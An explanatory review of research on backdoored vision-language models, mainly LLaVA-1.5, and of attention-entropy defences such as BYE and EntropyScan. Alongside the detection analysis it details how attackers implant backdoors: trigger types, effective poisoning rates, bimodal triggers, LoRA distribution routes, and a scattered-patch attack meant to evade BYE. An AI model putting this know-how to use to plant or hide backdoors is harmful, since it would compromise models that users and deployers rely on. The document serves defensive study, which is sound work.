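# Detecting backdoors in vision-language models from attention statistics

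## What is a backdoored vision-language model, and what can a defender inspect?

A vision-language model takes an image and some text, usually a question, and writes text in reply. Developers adapt such models to tasks like captioning photographs, reading medical scans and interpreting road scenes for driving systems. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into a model. The model answers normally unless its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, in which case it produces the output the attacker chose.

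Tests on ordinary images do not reveal the backdoor, so researchers have looked for traces of it inside the model. Some have examined attention, the weights that determine how much each piece of the image contributes at each step of the computation. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to pick poisoned examples out of a training set. (An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, is roughly the same as a vision-language model.) *EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to judge a finished model by comparison with a trusted one.

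### From image to answer

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in much of the backdoor research. The model consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model.

The vision encoder is a version of CLIP, a network already trained to match pictures with captions. It divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into squares 14 pixels wide, forming a 24-by-24 grid of 576 squares. For each square it computes a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers. The projector, a small two-layer network, converts each vector into the format the language model uses for words. *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports that, for one size of the model, the projector turns 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers into 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers. These output vectors are the visual tokens. Some other models merge or compress them at this point, but Rong and colleagues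 note that LLaVA-1.5 does not. Each visual token therefore still corresponds to one square of the image, so a researcher can draw attention over the tokens as a heat map on the picture.

Text also reaches the language model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own vector. The software replaces an image placeholder in the prompt with the 576 visual tokens, which form one continuous block among the text tokens. The language model (Vicuna, with 7 or 13 billion parameters) processes the whole sequence and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

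Training such a model takes two stages. In the first, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains, the encoder and the language model stay fixed while the projector learns from images with captions. The second stage, visual instruction tuning, uses examples that each contain an image, an instruction and a good answer. LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000 examples in the first stage and 665,000 in the second. People who later adapt the model to their own task usually do more visual instruction tuning, and most of the attacks below occur during this added training.

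### Queries, keys and attention rows

Inside the language model, tokens exchange information through self-attention, the mechanism around which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer architecture. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the layer takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every token j that i may attend to. It divides each product by the square root of the vectors' length d, and turns the results into weights with the softmax function:

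a(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

The output for token i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. If the scaled products for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Those three numbers are an attention row. Every row is a probability distribution, with positive entries that sum to 1 because the softmax divides by the total. More weight on one token therefore means less on the others. A mask lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The last token of the prompt comes after the image and the question, so its row covers the whole prompt. If the prompt has 576 image tokens and 60 text tokens, that row has 636 entries. The image entries sum to less than 1 because the text tokens also receive weight.

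Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The layers are stacked, so each one works on the output of the one below. The 7-billion-parameter Vicuna has 32 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), and each token has one attention row for every head in every layer. The first layer, layer 0, receives the visual tokens straight from the projector, before they have exchanged any information with the text.

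A large weight on a visual token means that the token's value makes up much of the sum at that step. The corresponding square of the image still may not have determined the answer, because many more layers follow.

### A backdoor in numbers

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the attack for image classifiers in *BadNets*. They trained a US street-sign detector that classified stop signs with a particular sticker as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on signs without a sticker fell by less than 1%.

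For the benchmark *BackdoorVLM* (2025), researchers did the same to LLaVA-1.5. Their trigger was a square of random noise, 30 pixels wide, placed at random in the image. They added it to the images in 1,000 training examples and replaced each answer with the same one-sentence refusal. They mixed these examples with 20,000 clean ones and fine-tuned the language model and the projector. The resulting model gave the refusal, word for word, on 99.3% of inputs with the patch and 0.1% of inputs without it. On a standard test of questions about images, it scored 75.2, against 76.7 for the original model.

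The 99.3% is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples the attacker altered, here 1,000 in 21,000, or about 5%. With only 200 altered samples, about 1%, the patch never produced the refusal. A model trained on poisoned data therefore may not contain a working backdoor, and a detector that classifies such a model as clean is arguably correct.

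A fixed refusal is the simplest target. The benchmark also has triggers that make the model append a phrase to a normal answer, drop its safety rules, say "banana" where the picture shows a car, or answer as if every picture were the Mona Lisa.

Attackers also differ in how much they control. A data-level attacker can only add altered samples to someone else's training set, which *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) treats as the weak but realistic case. A training-level attacker runs the training and can also choose the objective, for instance by adding a term that keeps some internal quantity looking normal. The backdoor can also be in the vision encoder rather than the language model. *BackdoorVLM* fine-tuned the vision encoder alone, and the patch still produced the refusal 99.8% of the time. The language model's weights are unchanged in that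 case, so its attention can change only because the visual tokens entering it have changed.

### Kinds of trigger

Five families of trigger recur in this literature:

- A local patch is a small square or sticker that covers one spot in the image.
- A blended trigger is a faint copy of another picture laid over the whole image; the *BackdoorVLM* researchers used Hello Kitty at a blending rate of 0.2.
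- A warping trigger, which *WaNet* (2021) introduced, adds no pattern and instead bends the whole image slightly and smoothly.
- A text trigger is a rare word or a set sentence in the prompt, with the image left alone.
- A bimodal trigger combines an image pattern with a text pattern, and the attacker wants the backdoor to fire only when both are present.

The trigger varies by attack. SIG adds faint sinusoidal stripes to the image, while ImgTrojan uses an entire specific picture as the trigger. *TCAP* (2026) tests its method for cleaning training data against five image triggers: patch, blend, stripes, warping and FTrojan, which hides its pattern in the image's frequencies.

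These families differ in how many visual tokens they alter. In a 336 by 336 pixel image, a 30-pixel patch overlaps between 9 and 16 of the 576 squares. Blending or warping the image alters nearly all of them, and a text trigger alters none. A statistic that measures how concentrated attention is on a few squares suits the patch, but there is no obvious reason it should work for the others.

Triggers also differ in how easily a model learns them. At a poisoning rate of about 1%, with the refusal as the target, LLaVA-1.5 learned text triggers perfectly (100%) and the blended image almost perfectly (97.3%), but did not learn the patch or the stripes at all. The researchers attribute this partly to area, since a pattern spread over the whole image is easier to pick up than a small one.

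After training on a bimodal trigger that combined a noise patch with the word "BadMagic", the model always refused when the word appeared alone and never when the patch did. The researchers partly corrected this by adding training examples that contained only half of the trigger and kept the normal answer. For one attack, VL-Trojan, activation by text alone then fell from 100% to 9.3%, while the full trigger still worked 98.8% of the time. Without such examples, a backdoor trained on a bimodal trigger is in practice a text backdoor, and a defender who inspects only the image may miss what activates it.

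### Low-rank adapters, and how a backdoor reaches a user

Most users fine-tune a vision-language model from a checkpoint, a file with a trained model's weights, instead of training one from scratch. Changing every weight takes a lot of compute and memory, so they usually use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). For a weight matrix W₀, LoRA leaves W₀ unchanged and learns a correction BA, the product of a tall thin matrix B and a short wide matrix A. The layer then computes W₀x + BAx. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model's behaviour. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8 (the number of columns in B), the correction has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. For GPT-3 at rank 4, Hu and colleagues reduced the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

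Two features of LoRA matter for detection. First, a LoRA fine-tune, honest or malicious, typically changes the weights that determine attention. LoRA's inventors applied it only to the matrices in the attention layers, though later users often adapt other matrices as well. Second, the owner can add BA into W₀ and distribute only the sum. Anyone who has the original W₀ can subtract it to recover the correction, but an honest fine-tune leaves a correction too, and nothing in the matrix is labelled as a backdoor. LoRA is no obstacle to the attacker. *BackdoorVLM* reports a 99.5% attack success rate through LoRA with the patch trigger at a 5% poisoning rate.

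One of the two main ways backdoors reach users is through downloaded models. Gu and colleagues described a user who downloads a model from an online repository, confirms that it is accurate on a validation set, and builds on it. Their street-sign backdoor even survived retraining. After they adapted the network to Swedish signs, it still performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that people publicly share a growing number of ready-made LoRA modules, some of them for vision-language models.

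The other route is a fine-tuning service, where a company trains a model on data that a customer uploads. The data may come from many contributors, and the company has little control over it. Rong and colleagues point out that a patch trigger suits this setting well, because an attacker can paste a patch into an image without access to the model.

### Three detection tasks

What a defender can do depends on what the defender holds.

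| Task | What the defender holds | What the defender decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a training set | All training samples, some perhaps poisoned, and the means to train | Which samples to remove |
| Screening inputs at run time | The model in use, and each input as it arrives | Whether to trust this input |
| Judging a finished model | The model's weights and some clean images | Whether to use the model at all |

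A poisoned training set includes images that contain the trigger, but a defender cleaning the set doesn't know which ones. The defender can train a model on the whole set, run every sample through it and look for a group on which the model behaves differently. BYE, a method from Rong and colleagues, works this way.

Run-time screening has a similar advantage, because an attacker must send the trigger to use the backdoor, and the defender receives the input that contains it. One such defence rewords the question and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously the same. In both tasks the defender can observe the backdoor while it is active, when its effects are largest. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) gives an example from a text-only model, in which one head spreads its attention over many words of a clean sentence but shifts it to the trigger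 word when that word is present.

A defender who inspects a finished model has clean images but no triggered ones, and does not have the training data, which stayed with whoever built the model. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared four earlier defences for vision-language models in *HalluProbe* and found that all four need triggered inputs and three also need the training data.

A defender cannot find the trigger by brute force. A 30-by-30-pixel colour patch has 2,700 values with 256 levels each, which allows roughly 10 to the power of 6,500 patches, and the trigger may not be a patch. If the model is a classifier, the defender can instead take each possible output in turn and search for a pattern that forces it. A vision-language model writes free text, so it has too many possible outputs to search this way. Guo and colleagues give this as the reason methods from image classification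 often work poorly on vision-language models.

Guo and colleagues and Ge and colleagues both assume that the defender has full access to the model's internals. The defender can then run the model on clean images, which lack the trigger, and record every attention row in every layer and the probability of every possible next token. Ge and colleagues also assume that the defender has a benign model of the same architecture for comparison, normally the developer's official release. Detection can only work if backdoor training leaves a side effect that appears on clean images and can be distinguished from the changes that benign fine-tuning makes to the same weights.

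## What do entropy and related statistics measure in attention over an image?

An attention row has several hundred entries, and a defender who wants to compare two models needs to reduce it to one number. BYE and EntropyScan both use entropy, which is low when a few tokens receive most of the weight and high when many tokens share it. However, they use different forms of entropy and combine the attention heads in a different order.

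### From an attention row to a distribution over the image

Both methods read the row of the last token in the sequence, because the model computes the next word from that position. BYE reads it once, at the start of the answer, while EntropyScan reads the new last row at every generation step.

Take again the row with 576 visual tokens and 60 text tokens. Let aⱼ be the weight on visual token j, and let m be the sum of the 576 visual weights, which is the share of attention that goes to the image. EntropyScan discards the text entries and divides the rest by m:

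pⱼ = aⱼ / m

The values pⱼ sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution over the image alone. Ge and colleagues divide by m because the raw weights depend heavily on how much total attention the image gets, and they want only how that attention is distributed within the image.

The softmax formula shows why this works. It divides every exp(sⱼ), where sⱼ is the scaled dot product for token j, by the same sum over all 636 tokens, so that sum cancels:

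pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ), with k running over the visual tokens only

The values pⱼ do not depend on the scores of the text tokens. Adding the same positive constant to every visual score raises m but leaves every pⱼ unchanged. The total attention on the image and its distribution over the visual tokens can therefore change independently, and p describes only the distribution.

Without dividing by m, the image's share of attention, the entropy depends on both that share and how evenly attention is spread within the image. If H is the Shannon entropy of p (defined below), the same formula applied to the raw weights gives m·H − m ln m. If all tokens have equal scores, the image gets 576/636, or 91%, of the attention, and the raw entropy is 5.85. Once the model has written 40 tokens of its answer, the image's share falls to 576/676, or 85%, and the raw entropy falls to 5.55. The entropy of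 p stays at 6.36 because attention within the image is still perfectly even.

It is unclear whether BYE makes this correction. Rong and colleagues describe the attention distribution as normalised, but their formula applies Shannon entropy to the raw visual weights. One simplified version of the method flags every sample with an entropy below 4.5. If the weights are normalised, 4.5 corresponds to even attention over about 90 tokens. If they are not, a sample could reach 4.5 only if the image received at least two-thirds of all attention, however evenly the model spread it.

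Dividing by m also discards the total attention on the image, so p would not change if a backdoor moved attention from the image to the question and left the pattern within the image alone. *TCAP* uses what p leaves out, the split of attention between system instructions, image and question.

### Three entropies

All three entropies below are zero when one token has all the weight and reach their maximum when all tokens have equal weight. Logarithms are natural.

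- Shannon entropy: H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ
- Rényi entropy of order q: R(q) = ln(Σ pⱼ^q) / (1 − q)
- Tsallis entropy of order q: T(q) = (1 − Σ pⱼ^q) / (q − 1)

Rényi and Tsallis entropy are both computed from the sum Σ pⱼ^q, where the user chooses q. Constantino Tsallis proposed the formula for Tsallis entropy in 1988, but Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, traces it to a 1967 paper by Havrda and Charvát.

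At q = 1 both formulas become 0/0, but both approach Shannon entropy as q approaches 1. For Tsallis entropy, when q is close to 1, pⱼ^q is approximately pⱼ + (q − 1) pⱼ ln pⱼ. The numerator is then about −(q − 1) Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, and dividing by q − 1 leaves H. Ge and colleagues try several values of q, including q = 1, which is Shannon entropy.

EntropyScan uses Tsallis entropy with q = 2, which reduces to

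T(2) = 1 − Σ pⱼ²

T(2) is the chance that two visual tokens drawn independently are different, where each draw picks token j with probability pⱼ. This is because the chance of drawing the same token twice is Σ pⱼ².

### A worked example

Attention over the 576 visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5 could be uniform, with every token getting 1/576 of the weight, or concentrated, with nine tokens sharing half of the weight equally and the other 567 sharing the rest. A 30-pixel patch covering nine squares would produce roughly the concentrated pattern if it drew half of the attention, but a small object in a clean photograph could produce it too.

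In the second pattern, each of the nine tokens gets 1/18 of the attention and each of the other 567 gets 1/1134. The Shannon entropy is ½ ln 18 + ½ ln 1134 = 4.96. The sum of squares is 9/18² + 567/1134² = 0.0278 + 0.0004 = 0.0282, so the Tsallis entropy is 1 − 0.0282 = 0.9718.

| | Even attention | Half on nine tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 6.36 | 4.96 |
| Rényi entropy, q = 2 | 6.36 | 3.57 |
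| Tsallis entropy, q = 2 | 0.9983 | 0.9718 |
| Effective number of tokens, Shannon | 576 | 143 |
| Effective number of tokens, q = 2 | 576 | 35 |

The change in the Tsallis value looks small because of the scale. Ecologists have the same difficulty when they measure species diversity, so they convert entropies into effective numbers. An effective number is the number of equally common species that would give the same entropy or, for attention, the number of equally weighted tokens. The conversion is exp(H) for Shannon entropy, exp(R) for Rényi entropy, and 1/(1 − T) for Tsallis entropy of order 2.

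In these units, the second pattern is equivalent to even attention over 143 tokens by the Shannon measure and over 35 by the order-2 measure. The drop of 0.0265 in Tsallis entropy therefore corresponds to a fall from 576 effective tokens to 35 by the order-2 measure. Any pattern with more than about 35 effective tokens by that measure has a Tsallis entropy between 0.97 and 1.

### The choice of q

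The two effective numbers differ because q determines how much large probabilities count relative to small ones. The table below applies other values of q to the pattern that puts half its weight on nine tokens. The last column gives the part of Σ pⱼ^q that comes from those nine.

| q | Effective number of tokens | Share of the sum from the nine tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 576 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 359 | 11% |
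| 1 | 143 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 57 | 89% |
| 2 | 35 | 98% |
| 5 | 21 | over 99.99% |

At q = 0, the measure is the number of tokens with non-zero weight. Softmax gives every token some weight, so this number is always 576 and carries no information. At q = 1, each token counts in proportion to its probability. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) identifies this as the only order that favours neither rare nor common types. As q rises above 1, the largest probabilities increasingly determine the result.

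With q = 2, Tsallis entropy is less sensitive than Shannon entropy to the tail of the distribution, which normally means the many tokens with small probabilities. This contradicts the reason Ge and colleagues give for choosing it, that it is more sensitive to the tail. If the nine favoured tokens keep their half of the weight and the other half moves from 567 tokens onto 189 of them, the Shannon effective number falls from 143 to 82, while the order-2 number falls only from 35.4 to 34.4.

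Leinster's description of entropy as expected surprise helps to explain the difference. Shannon entropy averages −ln p, which keeps growing as p shrinks, from 6.9 for a token with probability 1/1,000 to 11.5 for one with probability 1/100,000. Tsallis entropy of order 2 averages 1 − p, which barely differs between the two tokens (0.999 and 0.99999).

The claim would be correct if "tail" meant the few tokens with exceptionally large weights, which sit at the far right of a histogram of the weights. Ge and colleagues may have meant this, since a few over-attended tokens are a plausible trace of a backdoor. A defender who wanted a statistic sensitive to small probabilities would need q below 1.

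Ge and colleagues also credit the "non-extensive" property of Tsallis entropy, which means that when two independent distributions are combined into a joint one, their Tsallis entropies of order 2 combine as T₁ + T₂ − T₁T₂ instead of adding as Shannon entropies do. EntropyScan never forms a joint distribution, so it is hard to see how this property could affect its results.

The choice of q can even reverse which of two attention patterns counts as more concentrated. If a model spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens and gives almost nothing to the rest, its effective number is about 100 at both q = 1 and q = 2. Compared with the pattern in the table, its attention is more concentrated by the Shannon measure (100 against 143) and more spread out by the order-2 measure (100 against 35). Both results are valid, but Leinster warns that having so many measures available makes it easy to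 cherry-pick, and recommends plotting the effective number for all values of q.

### Where the attention falls

Entropy doesn't show which part of the picture the model attends to, whatever the value of q. Shuffling the 576 probabilities among the squares leaves every entropy unchanged. Leinster proves that the full curve of effective numbers over q determines a distribution except for which probability belongs to which item. This exception matters for images because no entropy would change if fine-tuning moved a model's focus from a dog to an empty corner of the photograph and the focus stayed equally narrow.

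Other statistics take position into account. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (Eguchi, 2026) builds on Rao's quadratic entropy, the expected dissimilarity between two random draws from a distribution. If the draws are image patches, chosen with probability proportional to their attention, and dissimilarity is the squared distance between them, Rao's entropy measures how widely attention is spread over the image.

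Nine tokens with equal attention weight have a Shannon entropy of ln 9, or 2.20, wherever they are in the image. Rao's measure does depend on their positions. If the tokens form a 3-by-3 block, it is 2.7, a typical distance of 1.6 squares between two tokens drawn at random by weight. If they are spaced eight squares apart in each direction, Rao's measure is 171, a typical distance of 13 squares. It would still not change if a compact block moved as a whole. Neither BYE nor EntropyScan includes a term that depends on the distance between tokens.

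### Tsallis against Rényi

For a single attention row, it makes no difference whether one uses Tsallis or Rényi entropy of order 2. Both are functions of Σ pⱼ², and

T(2) = 1 − exp(−R(2))

The two statistics rise and fall together, so they rank any two rows in the same order, and a cut-off on one can be converted exactly into a cut-off on the other.

EntropyScan computes the entropy for every head at every generation step and averages the results, rather than comparing single rows. An average of transformed numbers can rank models differently from an average of the originals. Suppose two models have two heads each, with effective numbers of 10 and 400 in model A and 50 for both heads in model B.

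| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average Tsallis entropy, q = 2 | 0.949 | 0.980 |
| Average Rényi entropy, q = 2 | 4.15 | 3.91 |

Model A is more concentrated than model B by Tsallis entropy but less concentrated by Rényi entropy. Averaging Rényi entropies is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the effective numbers, which is 63 for model A. Averaging Tsallis entropies of order 2 is equivalent to taking the harmonic mean of the effective numbers, which is only 19.5 for model A because small values dominate a harmonic mean. Reducing the second head's effective number from 400 to 200 would therefore barely change the Tsallis average.

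Within the entropy calculation, the two entropies can disagree only at the averaging step. They can also disagree at the later scoring step, which uses distances from the reference model's median, because converting one entropy to the other stretches some distances more than others.

Ge and colleagues report better detection with Tsallis entropy than with Rényi or Shannon entropy, but they do not give the order of the Rényi entropy they tested. If it was also 2, the advantage must come from these two steps. One likely source is the extra influence that the Tsallis average gives to a few very concentrated heads. This would be a better argument for the method than sensitivity to the tail, but it is an untested conjecture.

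### Averaging before or after

BYE and EntropyScan also differ in when they average over heads. BYE first averages the attention maps of all heads in a layer and then computes one Shannon entropy from the combined map. EntropyScan computes an entropy for each head and then averages the entropies. Each order hides something:

- Averaging the attention first hides narrow heads that point to different places: if 32 heads each attend to a different single token, the result is ln 32 = 3.47, the same as for 32 heads that all spread their attention over those 32 tokens.
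- Averaging the entropies afterwards hides whether the heads agree: the same 32 narrow heads get an average entropy of 0, and so would 32 heads that all attend to one token.

The entropy of the heads' average attention distribution is never lower than the average of their individual entropies, because entropy is concave. The gap grows as the heads' distributions differ more, so a defender who computed both would also learn how similar the heads are.

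The two orders also weight the heads differently. If BYE averages raw weights, as its formula indicates, a head that puts 60% of its attention on the image contributes twelve times as much to the combined map as a head that puts 5% there. EntropyScan rescales each head first, so both count equally. A head that attends mostly to text therefore affects the EntropyScan average as much as one that attends mainly to the image, even though the little attention it puts on the image may be distributed almost arbitrarily.

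Averaging the heads' Shannon entropies and taking the entropy of their averaged attention map are both poor ways to detect a change in one head. If all 32 heads attend evenly to the whole image and one then switches to a single token, the average entropy falls from 6.36 to 6.16. The entropy of the averaged map falls only to 6.29, assuming all heads give the image the same share of their attention.

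*DetectViT* (2026), a method for screening the inputs of image-only transformers, uses the variance instead. It computes the variance of the heads' Shannon entropies within each layer and keeps the largest value over all layers. In the example with one narrow head, the variance rises from 0 to 1.22. The premise is that a trigger captures some heads but not others, which makes their entropies unusually unequal. The method looks for this effect while the trigger is present, so a defender who has only clean images cannot count on seeing it.

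Results from text-only models give some reason for caution about averaging attention entropy on clean inputs. Lyu averaged it over all heads and found about the same values in clean and backdoored models, including models whose attacker had deliberately strengthened attention to the trigger. Lyu attributes the shifts that did appear to randomness in the data samples. Changes in a few heads may have cancelled out or been diluted, or the backdoors may not have changed entropy when the trigger was absent. EntropyScan averages over only the heads of layer 0 and only the visual tokens, so its average is more likely to show a local change.

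## How well does attention entropy pick out poisoned samples?

Cleaning a training set should be the easiest of the three detection tasks for an entropy-based method, because the set contains the triggered images. Rong and colleagues published one such method, BYE (Believe Your Eyes), at NeurIPS 2025. It worked well on the two models they tried, but mostly failed when a second group ran it on newer models and other triggers.

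### How BYE works

BYE takes a training set that may contain poisoned samples and returns a smaller one. It has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the whole set. If the set contains a backdoor, the model learns it.
2. Run every training sample through the fine-tuned model and calculate the Shannon entropy of its visual attention in each layer, at the first token of the answer. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, each sample gets 32 entropies.
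3. For each layer, fit two Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves to the entropies of all the samples, and calculate a separation index that compares the distance between the curves with their widths.
4. Keep the layers whose index is at least 2, and average each sample's entropies over those layers.
5. Fit two Gaussians to the averages, discard the samples that belong to the lower one, and fine-tune again on the rest.

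An index of 2 means the gap between the two centres is larger than the two standard deviations combined. Suppose the curves in one layer have centres at 5.0 and 3.5 and standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4. The gap of 1.5 is about twice the sum of the standard deviations, 0.7, so BYE keeps the layer. If the centres were at 5.0 and 4.6, the curves would overlap heavily and BYE would ignore the layer.

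The method needs no labels, clean reference data or second model. It relies instead on the assumption that the poisoned samples are the ones with low entropy.

### Does a trigger attract attention?

The assumption is plausible. All the poisoned samples in these experiments have the same answer, regardless of the image or question. The patch is the only part of the image that helps predict that answer, so training should make the model attend to it. Rong and colleagues call the result attention collapse.

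Two other groups have looked for the effect. *PurMM*, by Jiang, Liang and colleagues, used the same two models as Rong and colleagues and the same kind of trigger, a black square in the middle of the image. In the deeper layers, attention on triggered images was concentrated on the square. In the shallow layers, it looked much like attention on clean images, which fits how BYE selects layers. The two papers share an author, so this is not independent confirmation.

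Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, provide stronger evidence because they intervened on the attention. They fine-tuned the projector of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 3,000 samples, half of them poisoned, and found that the visual tokens with abnormally high attention lay where the trigger was. As they mixed the model's attention over the image with an increasing proportion of a uniform distribution, the attack success rate fell quickly. Once the attention was fully uniform, the backdoor stopped working, although the trigger was still in the picture. Distorting the pixels had much less effect. A more targeted intervention, suppressing only the tokens with unusually high attention, also disabled the backdoor, and the model could still describe the rest of the image.

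Attention to the trigger seems to be part of how the backdoor works in LLaVA-1.5. But half the training data was poisoned, far more than most attackers could manage.

### Results on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5

Rong and colleagues tested BYE on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, another open vision-language model. They used four datasets: ScienceQA (school science questions), IconQA (questions about abstract diagrams), Flickr30k (captions for everyday photographs) and RSVQA (questions about satellite images). In each dataset, they poisoned 10% of the training samples by adding the black square and replacing the answer with "Backdoor Attack!". The square's sides were one-sixteenth of the image's shorter side. In a square image scaled to LLaVA-1.5's 336 pixels, the black square is 21 pixels wide and touches four of the grid's 576 squares.

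In the table, precision is the share of discarded samples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned samples that BYE discarded. F1 is their harmonic mean. The last two columns give the attack success rate after fine-tuning on the full set and on the cleaned set. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | ASR, full set | ASR, cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
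| ScienceQA | LLaVA-1.5 | 98.8 | 94.7 | 96.7 | 97.3 | 0.1 |
| ScienceQA | InternVL2.5 | 92.4 | 97.9 | 95.1 | 97.1 | 9.0 |
| IconQA | LLaVA-1.5 | 99.9 | 86.4 | 92.7 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| IconQA | InternVL2.5 | 98.9 | 91.0 | 94.8 | 92.1 | 6.9 |
| Flickr30k | LLaVA-1.5 | 95.8 | 80.3 | 87.4 | 82.8 | 1.4 |
| Flickr30k | InternVL2.5 | 95.7 | 82.0 | 88.3 | 76.6 | 12.4 |
| RSVQA | LLaVA-1.5 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
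| RSVQA | InternVL2.5 | 99.1 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 7.2 |

ScienceQA has 6,218 training samples, of which about 622 were poisoned. With LLaVA-1.5, BYE discarded 589 of the poisoned samples and missed 33. It also discarded 7 clean samples. When a random 20% of the samples were dropped instead, the attack success rate was still 97%, because the poisoning rate didn't change.

A cleaning method does not have to find every poisoned sample. On Flickr30k with LLaVA-1.5, BYE missed 197 of 1,000 poisoned samples, about 2% of the remaining data, and the attack still almost always failed. *BackdoorVLM* also found that a patch trigger can fail to implant a backdoor when the poisoning rate is low. The results for InternVL2.5 are harder to explain, because on RSVQA the model gave the attacker's output on 7% of triggered images even though only two poisoned samples remained.

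BYE depends heavily on choosing the right layers. Rong and colleagues varied the threshold on the separation index for ScienceQA:

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all layers) | 48.1 | 95.2 | 63.9 |
| 0.5 | 67.8 | 94.5 | 79.0 |
| 1.0 | 96.9 | 90.7 | 93.7 |
| 1.5 | 97.8 | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| 2.0 | 98.8 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| 2.5 | 96.7 | 95.7 | 96.2 |
| 3.0 | no layer qualifies | | |

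When all layers are used, more than half of the discarded samples are clean. Any threshold from 1.0 to 2.5 works, which is reassuring because a real defender has no labels for tuning it. But no layer reached 3.0, even though the trigger was conspicuous and the model suited BYE. A trigger with a somewhat weaker effect on attention could leave every layer below 2.

The threshold also matters when the training set is clean. Fitting two Gaussians to any set of numbers will produce a lower group, so only the threshold can stop BYE from discarding good data. But it tests only whether the samples form two groups, whatever the cause. A clean dataset that mixed simple diagrams with crowded photographs might also pass, and BYE would then discard the diagrams.

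A fixed cut-off cannot replace the final clustering. With LLaVA-1.5, flagging every sample with an entropy below 4.5 gave an F1 of 72 on ScienceQA but only 29 on RSVQA, evidently because the usual level of entropy varies with the images and questions. The choice of clustering algorithm matters much less. K-means, a simpler method that assigns each sample to the nearer of two centres, came within 3.5 points of the Gaussian version on every dataset.

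Other patch triggers gave somewhat weaker results. On ScienceQA with LLaVA-1.5, moving the black square to a random position in each image lowered F1 to about 93. A checkerboard patch lowered it to 87.2, almost entirely because precision fell. BYE still caught 96% of the poisoned samples but also discarded roughly 150 clean ones. Rong and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows about the method and scatters several patches over the image to disperse the model's attention. F1 fell to 83.4, with a recall of 88.6%. The attack success rate after cleaning was about 1% or less in all of these cases, but every trigger was still a patch or a set of patches.

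### The retest on newer models

*TCAP* (ICML 2026) used BYE as a baseline for its own cleaning method, which scored far higher. The tests covered InternVL2.5 and two models that Rong and colleagues had not used, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL. The poisoning rate was again 10%, and the target output was still "Backdoor Attack!". The table gives BYE's results on ScienceQA. The last column is calculated from precision and recall, assuming 622 of the 6,218 samples were poisoned.

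| Model | Trigger | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of the set flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | Patch | 99.7 | 96.1 | 97.9 | 10% |
| InternVL2.5 | Blended | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | unknown |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Patch | 6.1 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 12% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Blended | 1.6 | 14.3 | 2.8 | 91% |
| Qwen3-VL | Patch | 14.5 | 99.9 | 25.1 | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL | Blended | 9.3 | 54.2 | 15.9 | 58% |

BYE's F1 was between 4.0 and 17.3 on all three models with stripes, warping and the frequency-based FTrojan trigger. Flagging the entire dataset would give a precision of 10%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 18.2. BYE exceeded that F1 only with patches on InternVL2.5 and Qwen3-VL.

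The TCAP researchers probably ran BYE correctly, because their score for patches on InternVL2.5 is close to the 95.1 that Rong and colleagues reported for the same model and dataset. The agreement is useful because the TCAP researchers had a rival method to promote, and baselines in such comparisons sometimes get less care.

The low scores come from different kinds of failure. On Qwen3-VL with patches, BYE flagged all but about one of the 622 poisoned samples, so patches are associated with low entropy in that model. But it also flagged roughly 65% of the clean samples, so a defender who removed every flagged sample would lose most of the training set.

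On LLaVA-NeXT with patches, BYE flagged 12% of the data and found 7% of the poisoned samples, which is worse than picking at random. Low entropy did not indicate poisoning there. BYE should have returned nothing if no layer separated the samples, so either some layer passed the threshold for a reason unrelated to the trigger, or the TCAP researchers relaxed the rule.

The most surprising result came from blended triggers on LLaVA-NeXT, where BYE discarded about 5,670 samples, only 89 of them poisoned. Since the set contained about 5,596 clean samples, BYE must have discarded nearly all of them and kept 533 poisoned ones. Consistent with this, the model fine-tuned on the remaining samples answered no ordinary question correctly and gave the attacker's output on every triggered image.

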